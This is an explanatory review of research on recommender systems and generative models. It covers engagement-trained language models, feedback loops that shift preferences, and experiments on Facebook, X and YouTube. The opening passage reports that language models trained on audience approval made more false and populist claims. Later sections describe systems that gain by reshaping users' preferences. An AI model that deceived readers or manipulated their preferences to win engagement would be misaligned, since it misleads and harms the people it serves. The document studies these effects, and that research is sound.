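Although the models were told to stay truthful, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave the toll as at least 78. Populist language in the election statements also increased, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama.

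The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with false claims nearly tripled, though more than 95 per cent still had none. Llama won more contests on social media while making fewer false claims, so winning didn't require them. Llama's sales pitches had more false claims after training, but the rise is too small to mean much, because three checks of the untrained model's pitches found false claims in anywhere from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent of them.

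The results also depended on who was in the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the work with readers defined only by facts such as age, education and income, instead of life stories. Misleading sales claims and populism still increased, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent respectively. False claims in election statements didn't change on average. Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media, which had increased with the first audience, fell slightly.

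Unlike simulated readers, real readers can buy the watch case and find out that it isn't silicone, check a claim elsewhere, or remember who misled them. El and Zou acknowledge that training on real people's reactions might therefore produce less deception. A simulated audience may also prefer texts that resemble its own writing. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), very close to the simulated result. That test shows only that the pitches appealed to people before they had bought anything.

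Some companies restrict this kind of training. OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Reputation and subscriptions

Each creator in the clickbait model makes one post and never meets the reader again. Real creators often want people to come back, and tricking them can reduce later views. Suppose an honest thumbnail brings a baker's first video 1,000 viewers, and half of each video's viewers return for the next one. The baker eventually gets 2,000 views. A misleading thumbnail brings in 1,500 viewers, but only a fifth return each time, for a total of 1,875 views, slightly fewer than with the honest thumbnail.

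If nobody remembers who made the video, nobody returns in either case, and the misleading thumbnail wins by 1,500 to 1,000. People are more likely to forget who made a video when their feed is full of strangers' posts than when it shows accounts they chose to follow. Reputation also works better for some claims than for others, because a viewer whose sponge collapses knows whom to blame, while someone who shares a false rumour may never find out that it was false.

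Subscriptions make a writer's reputation matter more, because readers pay for months of posts rather than one click and can cancel if the posts disappoint them. But paying readers may be no more typical than the people who like and share posts. If people with the strongest views are the most eager to subscribe, a writer who depends on them has a reason to become more extreme.

Platforms could also give creators and readers a signal other than popularity. Wu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond Likes*, built a system that uses a language model to rate comments on criteria from positive psychology, such as well-being and strength of character. In their study, feedback from peers made people follow popularity more closely, while feedback from experts shifted their preferences towards comments that scored well on these criteria. But creators could learn to game these criteria too.

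### Users who act together

Some users try to change what the system shows other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommender systems and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence others' feeds. Readers on TikTok have organised to promote books by authors from marginalised groups, whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

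Fedorova and colleagues explain mathematically how this can work. Many recommender systems predict a person's tastes from those of similar people by finding the few broad patterns that explain most of the data. If 90 people like layer cakes and 10 like rye bread, a system that can learn only one pattern will learn the preference for layer cakes and recommend them to everybody. If enough layer-cake fans also like posts about rye bread, the second pattern becomes strong enough for the system to learn, and it starts recommending rye bread to the rye lovers. The fans have to stop liking these posts before the system classifies them as rye lovers too and makes their own recommendations worse.

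To test this, Fedorova and colleagues trained a recommender on real reading records from the book site Goodreads. They then altered the records as if 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books had each added one of ten niche books to their shelves, along with other books by the niche authors. Recommendations for readers of those niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of mainstream readers.

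In the model, a successful campaign also benefits the platform it protests against, because the campaigners' extra clicks increase engagement. The platform therefore has little reason to fix the problem itself. A campaign can reward creators whom the ranking would otherwise have discouraged, but it relies on people pretending to like things, and a group that wants to spread a false rumour or push a rival's book down the ranking can use the same tactic.

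## How recommender systems and preferences change each other

The layer-cake fans in such a campaign only pretend to like rye bread, but someone who looks at loaves every evening for a month may end up wanting to bake one. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by what a system shows them. Researchers have mostly used mathematical models to study the feedback loop between a feed and its reader, which includes these shifts, because the process is slow and they seldom have access to platforms' data.

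### Two topics and one reader

A very small model, with invented numbers, shows how the process can go. A reader follows two topics, cakes and bread. Call the reader's interest in cakes p, so that p = 0.6 means they would like 60 per cent of their feed to be about cakes. Call the share of cakes the feed actually shows r. After each round, the reader's interest moves a tenth of the way towards what they have seen:

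new p = p + 0.1(r − p).

If the feed copies the reader's interest exactly, r equals p and nothing changes. But a system that ranks posts by predicted clicks will tend to give the favourite topic more than its share of the top places. Suppose it sharpens the reader's interest like this:

r = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

At p = 0.6, the feed shows 0.36/0.52, or about 69 per cent cakes. The reader's interest rises to 0.61, and the feed then shows 71 per cent cakes. Interest in cakes reaches 0.72 after ten rounds and 0.86 after twenty, and it keeps drifting towards 1. If interest starts at 0.4, it drifts towards 0 instead. If it starts at exactly 0.5, it stays there, but even a small deviation grows.

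A balanced feed changes people too. If the system always showed equal amounts of cake and bread, the reader who started at 0.6 would drift towards 0.5.

People also have tastes that come from their upbringing, their friends or their digestion, and these may pull them back. Suppose the reader's original taste was 0.5, and that each round it pulls them back by a share b of the distance:

new p = p + 0.1(r − p) + b(0.5 − p).

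Close to 0.5, the sharpening doubles any lean, so a reader at 0.51 sees about 52 per cent cakes. The feed pushes them further out by a tenth of the 0.01 gap, and their original taste pulls them back by b times 0.01. An interest of 0.5 is therefore stable only when b exceeds 0.1. With a weaker pull, a reader who starts at 0.6 settles somewhere in between:

| Strength of the pull, b | Interest in cakes in the long run |
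|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 0.12 | 0.50 |

So the same feed can turn one reader into a fanatic and leave another unchanged. Much of the difference between the published models is in whether they include anything that has the same effect as b.

### Interests that run away

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulate users whose interest in an item rises by a small amount when they click on it and falls by the same amount when they pass over it. More interest makes the next click more likely. Jiang and colleagues call a person's interests degenerate if they end up arbitrarily far from where they began.

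They prove that this happens under mild conditions to any item that the system goes on showing for ever. There has to be some level of interest above which a further rise is always possible and below which a further fall is. If each step is also limited in size, and the average push outwards never fades, the interest runs off towards plus or minus infinity and doesn't come back. (They add that a similar result holds if interest has a maximum and a minimum.)

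In this model, the recommender affects only how fast a user's interests run away. Jiang and colleagues compared five systems that each showed a simulated user five items at a time. Interests ran away fastest when the system always picked the items whose appeal was growing quickest. A system with perfect information about the user's current interests came next, followed by two standard methods that learn by trial and error. Random recommendations were slowest, but interests still ran away eventually. Making a recommender more accurate therefore doesn't prevent this. Some random exploration usually slows the process, but it can speed it up by revealing which items a person is most susceptible to.

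The only remedy they find is a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the system never has to show any item more than a fixed number of times. But an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and a feed could show somebody a new layer cake every day for years without showing them a new category.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that real systems don't treat items as unrelated, since a click on one cake changes the prediction for every other cake. Their model uses matrix factorisation, which scores items using lists of numbers, much as X does when it picks posts from strangers. A positive score means the user will probably like the item.

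Kalimeris and colleagues then assume that a user is slightly more likely to enjoy an item than the system expects if its score is positive, and slightly less likely if it's negative. The gap is largest for moderate scores and fades for extreme ones, because people with firm opinions rarely change them much. Each time the system corrects its estimate, the user's preferences have shifted again. They prove that this process can settle only if the system estimates that the user has no preferences at all, and that this equilibrium is unstable. From any other estimate, the estimated preferences get stronger at every step.

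In simulations with 100,000 items, the chance that the user would like an item moved towards 1 for items they already leaned towards and towards 0 for the rest. This happened even when only one item in a thousand belonged to a problematic category. The system still found those items for users inclined to like them, through borderline items that resembled both problematic and other items.

Three of the four authors worked at Facebook, and they tried a simple remedy there. They chose users for whom more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For one group of 37,000, they cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth, and they left a second group of the same size alone. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.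 This suggests the ranking had been showing them too much of it. But the experiment didn't measure anyone's preferences, so it can't show that those preferences had been growing stronger.

### Boredom and getting used to things

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) doubt the model of Jiang and colleagues because it allows a user's interest in something, such as layer cakes, to become infinite, which no real person's does. They also think Kalimeris and colleagues may have the causes wrong, because in that model the system's estimate directly changes what the user likes, whether or not the user has seen anything. They recommend starting from effects that psychologists have found in experiments, and they work through three of these effects.

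Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In 1968 a student covered entirely in a black bag attended a course at Oregon State University, and the other students went from hostile to friendly. In an experiment closer to advertising, each extra viewing of a made-up product raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the viewing drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. Curmei and colleagues represent mere exposure by moving a person's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows, exactly as in the two-topic model.

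Hedonic adaptation works against it, because pleasure fades and people return to their usual level. Listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in, and people who looked at the same painting three times for fifteen seconds liked it about 12 points less. The formula for this describes a steady drift back to a baseline, which is the same as the pull b.

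The remaining effect, operant conditioning, produces boredom. People come to like what turns out better than they expected and to dislike what turns out worse. Suppose a feed finds that somebody enjoys layer cakes and keeps showing that person more cakes. Each one is better than expected, so interest rises, but expectations rise too. Once expectations catch up, a single dull cake is a disappointment. Interest drops, and the next cakes disappoint even more, until the person loses all interest. Expectations then fall until something else pleasantly surprises them. In simulations, interests repeatedly rise and crash, and the swings get bigger as the system pursues engagement harder.

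Curmei and colleagues prove that preferences stay within bounds under any mixture of the three effects, but this doesn't guarantee variety. With mere exposure alone, a system that always shows the top-scoring item still draws the user's preferences all the way to that item. They also haven't tested their formulas on a real platform, and they know of no psychological study that found the oscillations. The measured effects come from experiments lasting between a few seconds and a few days, and nobody knows how they add up over years of use.

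### A generator in the loop

A generative model can go further than a recommender by producing more of whatever people chose last time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that is repeatedly retrained on the outputs its users liked best. Meanwhile, each user's taste moves towards the average of the model's outputs.

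If the company trains the system without outside data, any kind of output with a big enough head start takes over completely, and tastes settle on it. Which kind takes over depends on the starting point. If the company mixes in enough outside data each round, the system settles into the same balance wherever it started.

Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and a simulated user. The generator began with ten kinds of picture in roughly equal numbers. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes made up more than 95 per cent of the pictures after twenty rounds. When the user preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When real photographs made up 90 per cent of each round's training data, all ten kinds stayed close to equal. When real photographs made up only a third, but were weighted towards four kinds the researchers wanted to protect, each of those four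 stayed above the researchers' minimum of 8 per cent.

The experiment provides little evidence about changing tastes, however. The user wanted aeroplanes from the start and kept choosing them, which would fill the training data with aeroplanes even if the user's taste never changed. When Wei and colleagues varied how fast tastes adapt, the takeover happened much as before. The theorem about outside data is also very conservative. At the experiment's settings, it guarantees a single balance only if fewer than one training picture in ten billion is synthetic. The experiment therefore provides better evidence than the theorem does that a moderate amount of real data is enough.

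### The diversity paradox

A recommender system can widen the range of things each person chooses while narrowing the range chosen by the group as a whole. Suppose every household in a village bakes only its grandmother's cake, and a recommender then introduces them all to the same four new cakes. Each household now bakes a wider range than before, but the village as a whole may bake a narrower one, because the new cakes replace many of the old ones. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. Several studies have found it, while others have found that individuals' choices narrow as well.

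In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) studied how recommendations affect the diversity of what people consume, using simulations built on real records from 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They ran eight recommendation methods for two simulated years, retraining them each month, at first on all the data so far and later on only the latest year. They also varied the share of people's choices that came from recommendations, from none to all. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of it.

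At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations usually spread their consumption more evenly, particularly on Last.fm. Across all shoppers on Amazon, however, purchases became more concentrated, while the collective changes on Last.fm were small. With one recommendation method, the coefficient measuring concentration across all Amazon shoppers was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody did. In one comparison, as reliance on that method grew, purchases of coffee rose by 36 per cent and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent.

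So the paradox appears, at least for Amazon. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each simulated population over time, individual diversity fell steadily at every level of reliance. They conclude that the apparent diversification is an illusion and that the feedback loop ultimately narrows people's choices.

The fall in individual diversity also occurs when nobody follows any recommendations, so recommendations can't be its cause in that case. The likelier cause is the rule for what the simulated shoppers choose by themselves, which draws 40 per cent of the options from a shopper's own past favourites and another 40 per cent from whatever is popular with everyone. The simulation therefore shows that recommendations change the level of individual diversity, but not whether they change the trend. A change in the level can also be misleading. With one method on Last.fm, people's listening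 became more even mostly because they spread their attention differently among music they already played.

The level of variety and its trend are easy to confuse outside simulations too. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens as evidence that what people see and choose gets narrower over time, while Curmei and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that recommended films are more varied than the ones people find themselves. Both could be true, because recommended films can be more varied than others and still become less varied over time.

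### Changing people and profiting from it

Most of these models assume that what people see affects what they want, and in several of them even random recommendations change preferences. A separate and more worrying claim is that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period will gain by making its users easier to satisfy.

Another invented example shows the difference. Suppose the two topics are cakes and quarrels, and the reader's interest in quarrels, p, starts at 0.3. The chance that they click on a quarrel is p, but the chance that they click on a cake is only half of 1 − p, because people who love cakes are content to look without clicking. Interest again moves a tenth of the way towards whatever the feed shows, and it does not drift back on its own. At first, a quarrel has a 30 per cent chance of a click and a cake 35 per cent.

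| Over twenty rounds | Feed shows only cakes | Feed shows only quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks | 8.7 | 13.9 |
| Expected clicks if interests had never changed | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Interest in quarrels at the end | 0.04 | 0.91 |

A system that tries only to win the next click shows cakes every time. This changes the reader a lot, since their modest interest in quarrels almost disappears, but the system gains nothing from shifting their interests in this direction rather than the other. A system that plans twenty rounds ahead shows quarrels. Like a feed that converts Bob, it gets fewer clicks at first and more later. Judged by the interests the reader started with, it is the worse feed.

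*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for this. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn that behaviour, given enough capacity and data, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the example, the incentive to promote quarrels is present for both systems, but training for the next click hides it.

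A seemingly harmless change to how a program is trained can reveal a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to detect this. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training, which corrects each prediction by its own error, produced programs that predicted zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a widely used technique that runs many copies of a program side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. With this addition, programs often learned to make the worse prediction, which made the next round easier. The scoring rule hadn't changed, but copies that happened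 to make their own task easier scored better later and so were copied more often.

This is natural selection among programs, and nobody has to plan it. A company does something similar by hand when it tries several versions of its feed for a month each and keeps the one with the most engagement. If one version did well because it made users more predictable, the company would keep it without learning why it did well.

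Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They built the simulation so that recommendations would change users' interests whatever the training method, and tested whether the method made this worse. Under population-based training, users' interests began to change earlier, and they changed faster and further. Some of the possible gain in predictive accuracy came from losing users instead of changing their interests. A site that publishes inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, and its predictions then improve because the remaining readers are easier to predict.

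Their remedy is to keep moving each copy of the program between separate groups of users, so that it never stays with one group long enough to benefit from having changed it. This worked in the tiny tests but not in the news simulation. Even if the remedy removes the incentive to change people's preferences, the system may still change them by accident, and it has no incentive to protect them. They often prefer such a system to one that tries to keep people as they are, since good arguments ought to be able to change minds.

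It is unclear how many real systems plan far enough ahead for this to matter. The obvious candidates are recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow over a long series of actions. Researchers at YouTube and Meta have reported gains from such methods. But *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that they remain largely experimental and that few companies use them in production.

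### Estimating and penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate how a new recommender will change its users before they release it. The researchers train a neural network on records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose. The network learns to predict a person's next preferences, meaning the preferences that would best explain their next choice. The researchers then run the proposed recommender on simulated users. At each step, the recommender shows some items, and the network predicts a choice and a new set of preferences. They repeat this for as many steps as they want to look ahead.

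There is no neutral way to decide which predicted changes in preferences to worry about. Carroll and colleagues settle for flagging changes that stray far from two reference points: the person's initial preferences, and how those preferences would have developed under random recommendations, which they call the "natural" shift. They then train the recommender to do well on engagement measured against the person's current, initial and natural preferences together.

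The researchers tested this on simulated users who, in line with an economic theory, drift towards whatever preferences the feed makes convenient. They made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so that a system could gain by moving other users towards those preferences. The table gives total scores over a run for systems trained directly on these users.

| Engagement judged by | Next choice only, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Long-run, with penalty |
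|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-run engagement got the most engagement, but what it showed users was worth nothing by their original preferences. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction but less far. Penalising the shift kept people close to both reference points. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but a drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30 per cent, which would matter to a company that sells advertising. The penalised system got less engagement than even the short-sighted one.

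A real company couldn't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the exercise using only the learned model for training. Measured against the true preferences, the penalised system still did far better, with a total of 15.52 on the three measures compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised total at 7.17, more than double the true figure. A company relying on those estimates would have known that the unpenalised system was worse, but not how bad it was.

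"Natural" also doesn't describe the second reference point well, because a random feed changes preferences too. In the two-topic model, it pulls everybody towards an equal interest in both topics, and in the model of Jiang and colleagues it slowly drives interests to extremes. A person with no recommender would ask friends, browse a shop or go for a walk instead of seeing a random feed.

Carroll and colleagues gave their three measures equal weight, which raises the question of how heavy a penalty has to be. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, answer it for an idealised network of users whose opinions would settle down if the recommender left them alone. Their recommender earns points when its recommendations agree with people's opinions, which stands for engagement. It loses points for extreme opinions, for moving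 opinions away from where they would have settled, and for recommending too forcefully. In a simplified version with the same weights for everyone, the design is sure to be well behaved if

k > e² / 4c,

where e is the weight on engagement, k is the combined weight of the penalties on extreme and displaced opinions, and c is the weight of the penalty on force. Because e is squared, a company that doubles the weight on engagement needs four times the penalty to keep the guarantee. Without it, the policy that scores best may let opinions grow without limit. In other cases there is no best policy, because every policy can be improved a little and the improvements never reach an end. Real opinions don't grow without limit, so the result is best read as a warning to designers: a small penalty added to an engagement target may not restrain it even slightly in the long run.

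### What anyone has measured

The models differ most in their rule for how recommendations change a person, and that rule usually has the least evidence of any part of the model.

| Model | How the user changes | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Clicks raise interest, passing over lowers it | Assumption |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Liking runs ahead of the system's prediction | Assumption, resembling models of political opinion |
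| Curmei and colleagues | Familiarity, surprise and adaptation | Laboratory effects, with untested formulas |
| Carroll and colleagues | People drift towards convenient preferences | Economic theory |
| Wei and colleagues | Taste moves towards the average output | Assumption, prompted by studies of AI writing tools |

Carroll and colleagues' method could in principle replace such a rule with one learned from real users. The method would still depend on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and a recent field experiment shows that it is hard to tell from choices alone whether a preference has changed.

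In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the system raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

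The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent during the week and total use by 2.18 per cent. After the boost ended, total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher after eight. The feeds had also changed. Games' share of recommendations was almost 4 per cent larger than in the other group's feeds. The shares of anime, sport and astrology also rose, while those of books, cars and news fell.

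Luo and colleagues think many users already had a taste for celebrity entertainment that the system had underestimated. Because it rarely showed them any, they had few chances to reveal the taste, and the estimate stayed wrong. The reminder gave them a chance, and the system corrected its estimate and extended the correction to related kinds of video. In the two-topic model, this means that r changed and p may not have. From the usage records alone, the result could look like preference amplification, in which people see something new, acquire a taste for it and go back for more.

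The shift in what the system recommended supports this reading, and one clip of under thirty seconds is unlikely to have given anybody a lasting love of video games. But people also began watching a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category. Either a better-matched feed or a growing appetite for the app would produce that increase. The size of the effect is puzzling under both explanations. Only about one user in six saw a reminder because of the campaign, and Luo and colleagues estimate that those users' late-night viewing nearly doubled that week.

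A recommender system records much the same clicks whether it discovers a user's existing taste or creates a new one. A model trained on this platform's records could easily learn that celebrity clips change what people want, when the clips had only changed what the system showed. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask users what they wanted before and after, and randomly assign what they saw in between.

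## What experiments on feeds show about changing people

Several teams have randomly assigned people to different feeds and surveyed them afterwards. Almost all the teams asked about US politics, so the evidence concerns people's opinions of parties and policies more than what they want in general.

### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academics to test changes to its Facebook and Instagram feeds. Nearly 200,000 users volunteered, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. The academics had the final say over the analysis and took no payment from Meta, which could not block the results.

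In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with newest-first ones for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources and 43 per cent less uncivil content, though both were rare to begin with, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Their political knowledge, opinions on issues and feelings about the two parties did not change significantly. In another experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds for three months. These people saw much less political news, but their political attitudes didn't change either, Princeton SPIA (2023) reports.

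Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that people become more extreme because they hear mostly from their own side. They randomly chose half of 23,377 Facebook users and, in their feeds, lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leanings. On a typical day, people with unchanged feeds saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People with altered feeds saw 255, 92 of them from such sources.

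After three months, the two groups' political attitudes were almost the same. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out average effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight of their main measures. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. One measure was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

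The experiment changed less than it might seem. Political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, so most of the posts that disappeared were not political. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what people saw. People also reacted more often to the like-minded posts that remained. The newest-first feed is a flawed test for a different reason. It showed people more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and the effects of these two changes may have partly cancelled out.

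Everyone in these experiments was already using the platforms. If a feed changes people mainly in their first weeks or months of use, an experiment that switches it off years later may not detect that change. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the effects of earlier use, although their results didn't depend on how long people had been on Facebook.

### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed from accounts they followed. At the start of the experiment, about three quarters of the 4,965 American participants were using the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, so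 some people changed feeds in each direction and the rest kept the feed they had.

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed on newest-first | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
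| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off had almost no effect. The switch-off comparison had more than three times as many participants, so a reversal of the same size would almost certainly have been visible. Neither switch measurably affected party loyalty, affective polarisation or life satisfaction. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

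After seven weeks, people who were new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. If that isn't a coincidence, most of the change happens early. This would also explain why the effects on Facebook didn't depend on when people had joined.

Gauthier and colleagues think the results differ because of whom people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists and more conservative posts than the newest-first feed, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Some people who switched the ranked feed on began to follow conservative activists. The researchers looked at what these people's newest-first feeds would contain, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 per cent) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the ranked feed off kept following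 the same accounts, so they continued to see posts from many of them.

In a 2018 experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, which fits this explanation. People who leave stop hearing from the accounts they followed there, whereas people who only change the feed setting still hear from them.

The same thing could happen with cakes. If a ranked feed introduces a cook to twenty bakers of layer cakes and the cook follows them all, a newest-first feed will also be full of layer cakes. The models of changing preferences mostly leave out this lasting effect. In the model with cakes and bread, a reader's original taste could draw them back once the feed stopped influencing them. But a list of followed accounts keeps shaping what the cook sees until the cook edits it.

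A feed can therefore keep affecting people after a platform stops using it. If X ranked posts by engagement for a year and then gave everyone a newest-first feed, people would still follow the accounts they had found during that year. For the same reason, European rules that let users turn off profiling may protect them less than they expect. The 2020 experiments, too, show only that turning ranking off for three months didn't undo whatever effects it had already had. They can't show that it never affected anyone.

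The explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the newest-first feed were older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured. A more direct test would clear the list of followed accounts for a random half of the people who switch the algorithm off. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to be sure. Another platform, or X in another year, might push opinions in a different direction or not at all.

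### Half an hour of recommended videos

Critics of YouTube have described two ways recommendations might make people more extreme. In a "filter bubble", viewers keep getting more of what they have already watched. In a "rabbit hole", each recommendation is a little more extreme than the last. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both in four experiments with 8,883 people.

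The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and used YouTube's real recommendations. In the filter-bubble experiments, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each next video from four suggestions. For some people, two of the four agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed, while for others, three agreed and one disagreed. In the rabbit-hole experiment, the researchers chose the sequence, and the videos either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

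The more one-sided recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The opening video did affect the attitudes of people with moderate views, so the experiment could detect at least some changes of opinion.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a few partisan recommendations quickly turn ordinary viewers into extremists. They are weaker evidence about slower changes, because people watched for only 15 to 30 minutes. Nobody came back the next day to a feed shaped by what they had already watched, or spent months following a channel they had discovered. If a viewer chose at random, the one-sided system also raised the chance that the next video would agree with the last by only 25 percentage points, from 50 to 75 per cent. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or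 effects on small groups of vulnerable people.

### Demoting hostile posts

Researchers can also change a feed's content more precisely than by turning its ranking on or off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder posts on X as people opened the site. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

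The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and a browser extension changed people's feeds only during the last seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group. In the other, with 529 people, it added such posts to some feeds. The day after the experiment, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

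People also answered short surveys inside their feeds. Those who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported similar increases. But by the end of the study, the groups gave similar answers about their emotions over the past week. The feed may therefore have affected people's moods only while they were reading it.

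This experiment changed the amount of hostility people saw much more than the one by Nyhan and colleagues did. People whose feeds demoted hostile posts saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group. That could explain why this experiment changed feelings about the other party and the earlier one didn't. The effects are still uncertain, since plausible values for the warming run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and the true effect could be close to zero. Adding hostile posts increased people's exposure by only 23 per cent, yet the effect was about as large as that of removing nearly all of them. Adding hostility may affect people more than removing it, or the estimates may be too rough to compare.

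Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects, two degrees on a hundred-degree scale, with about three years of the usual rise in American partisan hostility. That comparison makes the effects sound large, and nobody checked whether they lasted beyond the following day. But three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and demoting hostile posts didn't measurably reduce engagement. If the effects did last, a platform could reduce partisan hostility with little loss of engagement.

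### Ranking for approval across groups

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* was a competition to design feeds that might improve relations between people, followed by a much longer experiment. Several of the designs drew on bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to groups who usually disagree.

Suppose bakers divide equally into a butter camp and an oil camp. A post mocking oil gets likes from 80 per cent of the butter camp and 10 per cent of the oil camp. A post on how to stop a sponge from sinking gets likes from 40 per cent of each. Ranking by total likes puts the mockery first, by 45 per cent to 40. A bridging system might instead score each post by its likes in the camp that likes it less, which puts the advice first, by 40 per cent to 10. X uses this idea in Community Notes, its system for adding readers' corrections to posts, and Meta has used it to rank comments.

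A post that provokes one camp into attacking the other gains less under such a ranking than under engagement ranking. But a post can appeal to both camps without being true or useful. Both might like the same bad tip about baking powder, and a sound experiment that favours oil might please only one.

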